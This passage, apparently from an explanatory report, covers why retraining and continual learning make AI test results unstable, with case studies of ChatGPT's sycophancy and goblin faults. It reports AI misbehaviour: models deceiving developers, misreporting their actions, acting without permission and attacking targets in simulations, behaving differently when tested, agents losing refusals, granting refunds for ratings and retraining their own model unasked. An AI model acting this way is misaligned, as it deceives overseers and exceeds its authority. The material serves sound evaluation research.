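Changing the data also means retraining, and a new run differs from the old one even if the data stay the same. A number called the random seed determines the random choices in training, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained 50 ResNet-50 image classifiers on the same photographs with different seeds.

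The copies scored almost the same on the standard test, averaging 75.9% with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the pictures, they averaged 19.7% with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, about 24 times as large. A copy's score on the standard test also did little to predict how well it would do on damaged pictures. Google Research's *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* reports the same pattern in larger models trained on much more data.

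D'Amour and colleagues call a training process underspecified when it can produce many models that do equally well on the usual test but differ elsewhere. Their example is an epidemic. Early on, the number of infected people grows at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the rate of transmission and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. If the data show growth of 0.2 a day, a β of 0.4 with a D of 5 days fits perfectly, and so does a β of 0.3 with a D of 10 days. In the standard model of an epidemic, about 15% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case and about 30% in the second. Because both pairs of values fit the early data equally well, the pair a learning program chooses may depend on where it started.

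The researchers found the same thing in language. They trained five copies of BERT, an early language model, and fine-tuned each one 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. All 100 resulting models scored between 0.87 and 0.90 on the standard test. But the correlation between how strongly a model associated jobs with women and the real share of women in those jobs ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. Two developers using the same training procedure could have released products with quite different gender biases and nearly the same test scores.

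Researchers have since repeated such comparisons with newer models. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) assembled 50 pretraining runs of models with 14 million to 410 million weights and identified some runs as outliers. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) found that larger models trained from different seeds become more alike again late in training, while smaller ones never do. The models' predictions agreed less reliably on rare words than on common ones.

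Scale seems to steady a model's average behaviour before its results on individual tests. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three runs of a model with 3 billion weights, each with a different seed, had average scores of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5. The paper tested an extra training stage, whose effect on one grammar test ranged from a loss of 0.3 points to a gain of 0.9, depending on the seed.

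The results of fine-tuning also vary between runs. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) trained a Llama model with about a billion weights on the same data with five random seeds. In the most extreme case, the score for harmful answers was 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the variation between training runs was roughly twice the sampling error of a test with 1,000 questions. Many published comparisons report only the sampling error.

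### What a new seed means for a repair

When ResNet-50 is trained repeatedly on identical data, its accuracy on pixelated pictures varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Assuming a normal distribution, two such runs would differ by at least five points about one time in seven. So if a developer removes some mislabelled photographs from the training data, retrains the model and finds that this accuracy has dropped by five points, the removal may not be the cause.

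To separate the two causes, she has to train several models with the photographs and several without, then compare the groups. Reusing the old seed doesn't solve the problem, because with some examples missing, the same random numbers produce different batches and the two runs diverge. Training several models is practical for a small classifier or a short fine-tuning job, but hardly practical for pretraining a leading language model.

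Overall accuracy may not show how much has changed either. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) gives the example of two models that are both 60% accurate but agree on only 20% of their predictions. If the developer replaced one with the other, accuracy would stay the same, but many users would get different answers.

Two models from the same training recipe may not be interchangeable in the way that two devices of the same approved type are for most purposes. The developer must therefore test the particular checkpoint she plans to release, even if she has retrained from scratch.

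### What stays predictable

Some properties of a model are much easier to predict. Average loss follows scaling laws, which are formulas that relate it to the size of the model and the amount of training data. Hoffmann and colleagues proposed a widely used one in 2022:

loss ≈ E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of weights, D is the number of tokens in the training data, and the other letters are constants that researchers estimate from smaller training runs. Developers use such formulas to plan large runs. Souly and colleagues, for example, trained their models on about 20 tokens per weight, following a rule from the same work.

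But the formula includes only the number of tokens, not their content. The 13-billion-weight model trained on 260 billion tokens, of which the 250 planted documents supplied about 420,000. Replacing those documents with the same amount of ordinary text would have left N, D and the predicted loss unchanged. The formula can therefore predict the average loss accurately without revealing the hidden fault.

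Many changes to the training data also have very little effect. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets and looked for 16 kinds of failure, such as deception and flattery. Ten of the datasets were deliberately harmful in some narrow way, and others contained a controlled amount of bad examples. Only about 22% of the combinations of model, dataset and failure in their main test set showed a clear increase in that failure. The researchers used multiple-choice questions, which may miss faults that appear in conversation.

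Researchers can sometimes explain a side effect once they have seen it. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) traces several odd behaviours to patterns that nobody meant to put in the data. Developers assemble post-training data from many sources, each with its own purpose, and may never check the whole collection. One model had learned to reject true statements. It did so less often when the researchers removed training examples that rejected false statements, or added examples that accepted true ones. Unintended patterns in the data can also explain faults in released products, such as ChatGPT's frequent mentions of goblins and the period when it flattered users.

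*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* found a few directions in a model's internal activity that insecure code and other bad training data all affect. When the researchers blocked these directions during fine-tuning, the rate of misalignment was 0.0% instead of 27.7%. Adding the same activity to a model that had received no bad training raised the rate to as much as 45.4%. Being able to both prevent and produce the misalignment is strong evidence that these directions help to cause it.

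Researchers still disagree about why emergent misalignment happens. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) argues that it follows from how the original model represents the training examples and the test questions, rather than from the model taking on a new persona. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, accept the persona account, but they found that training on human-written texts about villains and domination did not reliably cause misalignment, while training on questions and answers based on the same material did. So knowing that a dataset is about villains is not enough to predict how it will change a model's behaviour.

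### Predicting side effects before training

An explanation would be more useful if it could predict behaviour. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, showed that a model's internal response to a test question before fine-tuning can predict how well aligned its answer will be afterwards. But *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* reports that two simple measures failed to predict how the results would change when the questions were reworded or random text was added.

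In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) tested whether people can predict how a dataset will change a model's behaviour. They used a collection of 6,575 small datasets, each of which raised the rate of at least one of eight unrelated behaviours, such as resisting shutdown or recommending drunk driving. Many of the datasets looked like ordinary post-training data. Twenty-one machine-learning researchers read a selection and guessed which behaviour each dataset would cause. In 63% of trials, they named a behaviour that the dataset did cause. Random guessing would have been right 50% of the time, because many of the datasets caused several of the eight behaviours.

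A leading AI model scored 86%, partly because it often answered "resisting shutdown", which was correct for 67% of the datasets. On the harder task of naming the one behaviour each dataset was meant to cause, the model was right 57% of the time and the researchers 21%, compared with 12.5% expected by chance.

Ye and colleagues found these side effects in a small model with 1.7 billion weights, and 72% of the datasets had the same effect on all five other models they tried. Surprising effects transferred less often. The figure was 53% for datasets whose effect no AI judge had guessed correctly, compared with 84% for those that every judge had got right. Some effects did not reappear when the researchers fine-tuned the same model again.

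The researchers searched for datasets with surprising effects, so we cannot use their collection to estimate how common such effects are. It does show that there are many of them and that experts reading the data often miss them. At least one case occurred in a released product. Ye and colleagues report that training data about business skills made Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest, and that the company discovered this after deployment.

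The evidence supports a narrower claim than CACE. Average performance is fairly predictable, and most individual behaviours probably survive a small change in the data. But developers cannot yet read a dataset and reliably list the behaviours that will change. Some of that uncertainty comes from the random seed and will remain however well they understand the data. The rest comes from ignorance, which better forecasting can reduce.

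Chen and colleagues found that leading AI models did little better than chance when they forecast failures from the dataset alone. The researchers then built a forecaster that combines an AI model's reading of the dataset with records of how often each failure had occurred in earlier training. It was right about 70% of the time on a test set in which half the cases were failures.

Suppose it is equally accurate on real and harmless cases, and a developer applies it to 100 possible side effects, of which 22 are real. It would flag about 15 of the real ones and miss the other 7, and it would also raise about 23 false alarms. That could help her decide what to test first, but if she tested only what it flagged, she would release the model with those 7 faults.

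## Why did tests miss faults that new training put into ChatGPT?

OpenAI has described two faults that reached ChatGPT's users despite its tests. In April 2025, an update made the model flatter people, and from November 2025 successive models mentioned goblins more and more often. Laboratory experiments had shown that training can have side effects like these. The company's accounts also describe how its staff read the warning signs and what they did about them, which experiments cannot show.

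### An update that flattered users

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT. It was sycophantic, meaning it pleased users at the expense of honest or sensible answers. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The fault came from new post-training. OpenAI's reinforcement learning combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. The signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the changes in the update, taken together, weakened its primary reward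 signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when developers tested it separately, but OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes may have caused the problem in combination. Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a poor business plan, and the existing rewards give a frank answer 8 points and a flattering one 5. Two changes then each add 2 points for flattery. The frank answer still scores higher with either change alone, 8 to 7, but with both changes the flattering answer scores higher, 9 to 8.

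This may explain how the fault arose, but not how it got through, because OpenAI also tested the combined model before releasing it.

### Good scores and uneasy testers

The company's offline evaluations, which use prepared questions, covered subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality, and the results generally looked good. Its safety evaluations dealt mostly with harm caused by malicious users. In an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small group of users and compares the results, people seemed to like it.

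The A/B test was weaker evidence than it appeared. One of its measures was users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the new training had rewarded the model for earning good ratings. Its ratings would therefore tend to rise whether its answers had improved or only become more flattering. Flattery could also raise the other measures, which included users' preferences between two answers and how much they used ChatGPT.

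OpenAI also asked experienced staff to talk to the model, in what it calls "vibe checks". Some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were concerned about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. The company had to choose between good test results and an impression its testers could not quite put into words. It released the update, and later described this as "the wrong call".

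No test in the release process measured sycophancy. Yet OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, already discouraged it, and the company's researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. A basic test would not have been hard to write. A tester could show the model the same weak poem twice, once as the user's own work and once as a stranger's, and check whether the praise changes.

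By Sunday, two days after the release, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night, it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then promised to add sycophancy tests and to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a release, even when the only evidence was a tester's judgement and the A/B results looked good. It also planned an optional trial phase for users who want to give feedback before a launch. The company had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle, but it promised to explain even small updates in future.

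### Where the goblins came from

The other fault was mostly harmless, but it took much longer to explain. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT was overfamiliar. OpenAI looked into the model's verbal habits, and a safety researcher who had come across "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for those words to be included. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and "gremlin" by 52%. The increases did not seem especially alarming at the time.

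A larger rise with GPT-5.4 prompted another investigation, which found that the creatures were especially common in responses to users who had chosen "Nerdy", an optional personality instructed to be playful. Nerdy produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. On average, a Nerdy response therefore contained about 78 times as many mentions of goblins as other responses did.

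The instructions were only part of the cause. OpenAI had also trained the model with a reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style. Staff compared how that reward scored different answers to the same task. In 76.2% of the datasets they audited, it tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than answers without them. That figure shows how widespread this unintended preference was, but not how strong.

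The reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, but a third of all goblin mentions came from responses without them. When OpenAI tracked both kinds of response during training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in each. This supports OpenAI's view that the habit spread from the Nerdy training, though the two rates could have risen together for some other reason. A second training run without the Nerdy reward would give stronger evidence.

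The habit could also reinforce itself. The reward made goblins more common in the model's practice answers. Developers then used some of the model's answers as examples for fine-tuning, which made the habit stronger. When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins, and unusually many that mentioned raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

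This is Cao and Yang's problem of lineage in a commercial product, so removing the faulty reward was not enough.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026. For later training, it removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered out data containing the creature words. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. As soon as employees began testing it in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, they noticed that it mentioned goblins too often. They knew the fault well by then but had no quick way to remove it from the weights, so they added an instruction telling the model to avoid it.

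### What the repairs left in the weights

OpenAI removed everything the April update had done to GPT-4o's weights by restoring an earlier version that had never been through that training. It did not have to work out which ratings had caused the harm or subtract their effects. But a rollback also discards whatever was good in the update and brings back the old version's faults, and OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time before April.

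A rollback also requires a recent checkpoint without the fault. OpenAI had one in April 2025 because a single update had caused the trouble and users exposed it within days. But the goblin tic had built up over several generations of models. To remove it with a rollback, OpenAI would have had to return to a model from before GPT-5.1 and give up months of progress.

Correcting the reward and the data made the habit less likely in future models, but did not change the weights of models that OpenAI had already trained. The filter was practical because "goblin" is an easy word to search for. It would not have found the preference for cats that Cloud and colleagues passed on through lists of numbers, and it may miss passages in the same playful style that mention no creatures.

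The instruction in Codex suppressed the habit without removing it. OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without that instruction, for users who want the creatures back. Bringing back goblins is harmless, but a dangerous habit suppressed the same way could also return.

Retiring the Nerdy personality also left the model's weights unchanged. Goblin mentions in one version of GPT-5.4 fell after users could no longer select it. But GPT-5.5, which never offered Nerdy, mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 had, so by then the habit no longer depended on the instructions that had first encouraged it.

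In both incidents, OpenAI used an instruction as a quick repair. The one for GPT-4o was needed only until the rollback was complete, but GPT-5.5 could not be replaced because there was no version without the fault.

### A release that the tests stopped

OpenAI's tests do sometimes prevent a release. The company planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 as the successor to GPT-6 Astra in ChatGPT and Codex, but cancelled it in September after alignment tests, which check whether a model does what people intend. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, is quoted in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026) as saying that the model had improved on "laziness" but fell short on staying within its authorised task and on telling users accurately what it had done.

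The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026) adds, from the Wall Street Journal's report, that GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported its actions. It also continued with tasks without asking permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools or services when that could be unsafe. Jain's statement does not establish that these faults were connected to the reduction in laziness, though a model that gives up less easily might also push past more limits.

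Tests stopped this model but not the flattering one partly because OpenAI had changed the consequences of a bad result. In April 2025, it used its evaluations of deception mainly to track progress, and a poor score did not directly block a launch. By the time of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI had an alignment evaluation that could block a model even from internal use.

The company had also learned more about what to test. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* described a model trained for long tasks that a limited number of staff had been using. They saw failures that none of the existing pre-release tests had caught, and OpenAI paused access, then built new tests from those failures. OpenAI reports that when it improved the model's results on these tests, the model also behaved more safely in real use. One of the tendencies it worked on was taking unwanted actions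 without permission, which is close to what later counted against GPT-6.1 Astra. The tests may have caught this fault partly because the people who write them had already seen it in an earlier model.

*Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) says that OpenAI planned to keep the same base model for later versions of GPT-6. If the faults came from post-training, developers can go back to the weights from before that stage and train them differently. This resembles the GPT-4o rollback, except that it happens before users receive the model.

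However, the predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had passed OpenAI's checks and gone on sale on September 3. On September 28, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that the model carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Jackson recounts that it created fake identities to deceive developers and delivered malicious code to open-source projects. So OpenAI's tests could detect a model that overstepped its authority, but a model could also pass them and then overstep its authority in someone else's test.

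### Missing tests and lasting limits

In the sycophancy incident, OpenAI failed to test for a known problem. It had a written rule against the behaviour, and some of its staff sensed that something was wrong. Treating the incident as proof that nobody can test a learned system adequately would be too generous to the company.

The goblins are harder to classify. Nobody could reasonably have been expected to write a test for goblins in 2025. A developer could give the old and new models the same prompts and compare how often they use every word, but she would then have to decide which differences matter. If she checked 50,000 words and flagged any change that would occur by chance only 1% of the time, she would get about 500 false alarms, along with many real changes that do no harm. OpenAI did measure the rise in "goblin" after GPT-5.1 and decided, understandably, that it was minor. But the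 rise was also a sign that a reward was changing behaviour outside the setting it was designed for.

OpenAI has since developed a broader check called Deployment Simulation. It removes the older model's answers from recent conversations and has the candidate model write new ones, according to The Daily Pac's *OpenAI’s Deployment Simulation Extends Pre-Deployment Risk Assessment to Agentic Coding* (2026). Evaluators then look for new kinds of failure and estimate how common they will be after release. According to AlgeriaTech, the company replayed 1.3 million conversations and correctly predicted the direction of change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for standard benchmarks. It also found a fault in GPT-5.1, nicknamed "calculator hacking", that traditional testing had missed.

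A check like this would have had a good chance of exposing both ChatGPT faults, because neither was rare. But it works only if the evaluators recognise bad answers. If they had judged GPT-4o's answers by how much users would like them, they would have repeated the mistake of the A/B test.

The method also cannot measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A fault that occurs once in 10 million messages would most likely not appear in 1.3 million replayed answers, but a service answering a billion messages a day would produce about 100 cases daily. More replays would lower the threshold but not remove it.

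Another weakness of replaying old conversations is that the users in them were responding to the old model. If a new model encourages someone's bad idea, that person's next message may be different, and so may the answer after that. Replacing a single answer cannot show where the conversation would have led. Trials with real users can show this, but by then the model is already affecting people.

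Developers can usually write a test for a fault once they know about it. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes its fixed tests as "measuring known risks", which is what they are good at. Each incident adds to the list of known risks, but new training may change a behaviour that is not yet on it.

Some models may also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. GPT-6 Astra often appeared to detect that the UK institute's scenarios were simulations, yet it still attacked targets it had described as real. This makes a bad test result hard to interpret, and a good result from such a model would be even harder to trust.

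## Why do test results expire when a system keeps learning after release?

OpenAI introduced both ChatGPT faults through planned training, so it had checkpoints it could test before users received them. Developers may never get that chance with a system that learns while people use it. In an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Fazl Barez imagines a coding assistant called CodeBot, whose weights change whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. Before release, evaluators confirm that CodeBot refuses to write malware. Six months later, its weights differ from the ones they tested, although nobody has released a new version. Barez says that such an evaluation has a "half-life", although, unlike with uranium, nobody knows how fast CodeBot's test results go out of date.

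### What an interaction leaves behind

Pacchiardi and colleagues classify systems by where each one stores the effects of past interactions. The table lists each level and the simplest way to undo an unwanted change there.

| Level | What changes during use | How long the change lasts | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Nothing | Not applicable | Not needed |
| In-context | The text of the current conversation | Until the session ends | Start a new session |
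| Storage-based | Saved notes, files or records | Until someone deletes them | Erase the entry |
| Parameter-based | The weights, or the way the system's parts connect | Until later learning overwrites it | Restore an earlier checkpoint |

Chat products with a memory feature already combine the in-context and storage-based levels, while their weights stay fixed.

Erasing a stored note is simple if the system has made nothing else from it. But if an agent writes a page of advice based on its last 20 jobs, and one of those jobs taught it a bad habit, deleting the record of that job leaves the habit in the advice. The operator can at least read and correct the page, or delete every note and return to the system that the testers saw.

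When a system stores a lesson in its weights, a developer can't read it as she could a written page. She can use a log to find when a bad interaction changed the weights, but subtracting that change doesn't correctly undo its effect once other updates have followed. She can restore a checkpoint from before the interaction, but this also discards everything the system has since learned from every user.

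Barez does not count memory features as continual learning, because they do not change the weights. That definition makes sense for planning a repair, but one that includes memory features is more useful for judging whether last month's test still holds, because stored notes can change a system's behaviour a great deal.

### The same question on a different day

In the notation of Pacchiardi and colleagues, a system's answers depend on its internal state, z. After each turn, the system updates z using the input it received, the answer it gave and any feedback:

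new z = update(old z, input, answer, feedback)

A question that a tester asked before release may therefore get a different answer later.

If the delivery-time model keeps learning after release, its test results can expire. It starts with its correct weight of 2.36 minutes per kilometre and estimates about 24 minutes for a 10-kilometre trip. One copy goes to a crowded city, where its first 2-kilometre trip takes 12 minutes. Another goes to a village, where a trip of the same length takes 3 minutes. The same learning rule as before raises the city copy's weight to 2.65 and lowers the village copy's to 2.29. Their estimates for the 10-kilometre trip are now about 27 and 23 minutes. Both changes are improvements, but the 24 minutes recorded by a tester no longer matches either copy's estimate.

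A system's answers can also affect what it learns next. If the longer estimates discourage city customers from ordering from distant restaurants, the city copy will receive data on few long trips and have little chance to correct its estimates for them. Pacchiardi and colleagues expect such feedback loops to make behaviour harder to predict than if the training examples came from a fixed source.

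Comparing a system's states directly would mean comparing billions of numbers with no obvious meaning, so the researchers describe the system by its capabilities (what it can do) and its propensities (what it tends to do, such as refusing certain requests). As the system learns, its capabilities and propensities follow a path, or trajectory, and a test before release measures only the starting point.

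### How ordinary use can change behaviour

CodeBot could stop refusing to write malware even if no attacker ever used it. When it refuses, users sometimes object that they are security professionals and need the code to test their own systems. Barez points out that most of them are telling the truth. If CodeBot learns from user satisfaction, it will learn that giving in after an objection usually works. User feedback would not correct this, because an attacker who gets working malware is also satisfied.

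CodeBot may also become more capable than its testers recorded. If security researchers discuss software vulnerabilities with it every day, it may learn to exploit them. Abilities can also transfer between subjects. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite evidence that adding computer code to pretraining improves a model's reasoning in ordinary language. A finding that a system has only "limited capability" in some dangerous area could therefore become false after the system learns about a different subject.

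Someone may also steer the learning on purpose. Pacchiardi and colleagues imagine an attacker who sends a long series of individually harmless chemistry questions that gradually shifts the point at which the system refuses.

The usual example of steering is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew within a day because it was posting racist and abusive messages. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack by users who had exploited a vulnerability. Some of the worst posts appeared because users told Tay to repeat their words, which requires no learning, and Microsoft did not explain in its public apology how much of the rest came from what users had taught it. Tay is therefore poor evidence about what happens to a model whose weights change in use, though it does show how quickly strangers will try to corrupt a public chatbot.

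Testing more often could create another problem, because a system that learns from all its interactions will also learn from the tests. Barez worries that it could learn to pass them without becoming safer, or learn to recognise the formal, systematic questions that evaluators ask and be careful only then. Evaluators can prevent the system from learning directly from the tests by copying it and switching off the copy's learning before they test it.

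### Losing refusals through harmless lessons

Most experiments use a single round of fine-tuning to represent learning after release. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) summarises earlier studies, which found that fine-tuning on as few as 100 harmless examples can severely weaken a model's safety training. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) treats this weakening as a structural property of fine-tuning.

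That seems too strong. In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that training on ordinary harmless data did comparatively little damage. Training models to answer harmless requests they had been refusing by mistake did much more damage, as the models also became more likely to answer harmful requests. This happened only when the training required a large change in behaviour and the models could not rely on a superficial feature of the training requests instead.

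A user who talks CodeBot out of a mistaken refusal gives it this kind of lesson. Wang and colleagues designed their examples to have a strong effect, so real users' corrections may have a weaker one. Even so, to judge whether a lesson is safe, a developer has to know both its content and what the model would have done before learning it.

Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, attribute the loss to catastrophic forgetting and tried several remedies from research on continual learning. They fine-tuned small language models on mathematics problems, on judging whether a sentence is positive or negative, and on programming. The most successful remedy, dark experience replay, keeps a store of dangerous requests along with the scores that the safe model gave to possible next words in its refusals. It then trains the model to reduce a combined loss:

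loss = error on the new task + λ × (current scores − stored scores)²

The second term is zero while the model responds to the stored requests as it did before, and grows as its responses diverge from the earlier ones. λ sets the term's weight relative to the new task. In tests with three model families, harmful requests succeeded less often than after ordinary fine-tuning, and the models still learned their new tasks. But the store directly protects only the behaviour it contains, so filling it with refusals to write malware does not directly help keep the model honest.

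Forgetting may not be the whole explanation either. *RefusalGuard* (2026) tracked the internal activity associated with refusals while a model trained on ten harmful examples, and concluded that ordinary catastrophic forgetting does not adequately explain the loss. This finding may not apply to training on harmless examples.

Curing catastrophic forgetting would not solve the problem in Barez's example, where CodeBot learns from its users that giving way is the right response. CodeBot does not need to forget anything to learn this. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning who now works on continual learning at his company Oak Lab, calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. If he is right, CodeBot could keep its old skills while learning new ones, but a better memory would also help it keep the lesson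 about giving way.

### Agents that change themselves

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to continual learning because it studies systems that learn from their own experience. In one method, a language model writes its own programming problems and then trains on solving them. Over 200 training steps, with a test every ten, the model's share of safe answers to harmful requests drifted down, although the training material contained nothing explicitly unsafe. A short round of safety training afterwards raised the share for one model trained this way from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its starting level.

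They found a much larger change in a coding agent whose weights stayed the same. The agent, built on the open model Qwen3-Coder-480B, worked through a set of real software problems three times and wrote down strategies that had helped. The researchers then asked it for malicious code. It refused 99.4% of these requests without the notes and 54.4% with them. The share of attacks that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. In the remaining 25% of cases with the notes, the agent neither refused nor produced what the attacker wanted.

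Telling the agent to treat its notes as references and make its own decisions raised refusals to 66.9%. Deleting the notes would restore the original agent, since the weights had not changed, but it would also erase what the agent had learned about fixing software. To delete only the harmful part, the operator would have to identify the notes responsible, and the notes were about programming strategies, not malware.

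In another experiment, a simulated customer-service agent stored records of its past cases and the ratings it received. Shao and colleagues gave it ten test questions every ten rounds, which is too few for precise estimates. Its behaviour was stable for 50 rounds and then suddenly became much worse. According to the logs, between rounds 50 and 60 it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, after which it associated refunds with good ratings. A tester who stopped after round 50 would have reported a stable agent.

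Agents can also change by rearranging their own steps. Shao and colleagues let software redesign an agent's procedure to improve its programming results. Refusals fell from 36.3% to 5.6% under the new procedure, which had seemed harmless because it only generated three answers and combined them into one. They fell partly because the final step could favour the most detailed answer, and the most detailed piece of malicious code can be the most harmful.

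### Testing where a system could go

Pacchiardi and colleagues consider the ideal, testing after every change, infeasible for a general-purpose system that learns separately from each user, so they want evaluators to study trajectories instead. Before release, evaluators would put many copies through long periods of simulated use in a sandbox, an isolated test environment. Some copies would follow a script, some would interact with simulated users who react to them, and others would choose their own tasks. At regular intervals, the evaluators would switch off learning and measure each copy's capabilities and propensities.

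If 30 of 1,000 simulated CodeBots ended up with weakened refusals, the developer could estimate the risk at about 3%, provided the simulated users resembled real ones. If no CodeBots ended up with weakened refusals, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, by the usual statistical rule. With a million users, up to 3,000 copies could then be faulty.

The sandbox runs would also provide training data for a monitor that forecasts how a system's behaviour will change, based on its current state and likely next interactions. Ideally, the monitor would also warn when its forecasts became unreliable or when somebody seemed to be steering the system. Pacchiardi and colleagues mention an early example, a statistical model that predicts how a language model's behaviour shifts as evidence builds up within one conversation.

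Forecasting would be very difficult if the learning process were chaotic, as the weather is. Suppose two copies of CodeBot differ by one part in a million, and each session doubles the difference. After 20 sessions, the difference is about a million times larger. Measuring the starting state twice as accurately would extend a useful forecast by only one session. Pacchiardi and colleagues think chaos is plausible in continual learning but do not show that it happens.

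Sandbox tests may also miss some of a system's attractors. In a dynamical system, an attractor is a region that nearby trajectories move towards and then stay in. The customer-service agent may have had one. Once it began granting refunds and getting high ratings, each new rating reinforced this behaviour. A copy that never received the unreasonable request might have stayed careful indefinitely. Testers can't rule out such a region with any number of good runs, although one bad run is enough to reveal it. An attacker can also search for the rare inputs that lead there.

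Developers might avoid these problems by choosing a contractive learning rule, under which the differences between copies shrink as they learn from the same inputs. The one-weight model that moved halfway to each target worked this way, since the effect of a bad example halved at every step. Such a rule makes behaviour predictable over a long period, but the effect of every good example halves too. Pacchiardi and colleagues also suggest limiting how much experience a system can accumulate, and automatically pausing or reversing its learning when forecasts fail.

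Barez also proposes architectures that separate the parts that encode safe behaviour from the parts that learn. He suggests checking after each update whether the internal mechanisms behind refusals are still intact, which might reveal damage before behaviour changes. But the methods for finding such mechanisms were designed for models that do not change, and he calls this a research gap.

The filters developers already use on a system's outputs can block some plainly harmful text, whatever the system has learned. But developers set them up using the version they tested, so the filters may miss a new kind of fault or block something the system has since learned to do properly. In older research on online learning, a system takes on one well-defined task after another, and researchers can test everything after each step. Testing this way would suit a spam filter, but it wouldn't suit a million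 personal assistants.

The most serious objection is that every general-purpose system that keeps learning may have chaos, multiple attractors, or both. Pacchiardi and colleagues accept that this is possible and reply that only experiments can settle it. They want evaluators to start with the memory features and long conversations that people use today. Their proposal is still a research plan, which better describes what evaluators need to measure but includes no results showing that forecasts work on a product in use.

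### Products that learn from live use

At the end of 2026, the leading general-purpose models still had fixed weights between named versions. In January, Barez said continual learning at scale was "pretty far" off for such models by the standards of AI development. Cursor's coding products are the clearest exception.

Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how it learns from which suggestions users accept. In a simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is:

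0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore gets the most reward on average by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Cursor's new version made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Under this simplified rule, though, an insecure suggestion gets the same reward as a secure one if the user accepts both.

This form of training needs data from the model currently in use, because users' reactions to an older version may not apply to the new one. Cursor therefore releases new weights often. It takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release a Tab checkpoint and collect the data for the next step, while most other providers release a new model every few months. The three developers describe no safety test between one Tab checkpoint and the next.

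Cursor updates its agent Composer as often as every five hours and runs automatic tests each time, including its own CursorBench. Jackson and colleagues also compared versions by testing them with real users. For Composer 1.5, the share of edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

Bonifacic (2026) reports in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* that Cursor became Grok Build in November 2026 but kept the software that connects its models to users' code. Jackson and colleagues described the five-hour cycle before this change, so the schedule may now be different.

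A system can also get new weights without its developers planning it. In experiments for Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, a coding agent doing routine maintenance retrained and replaced the model that powered it, although nobody had told it to.

### Updating in batches

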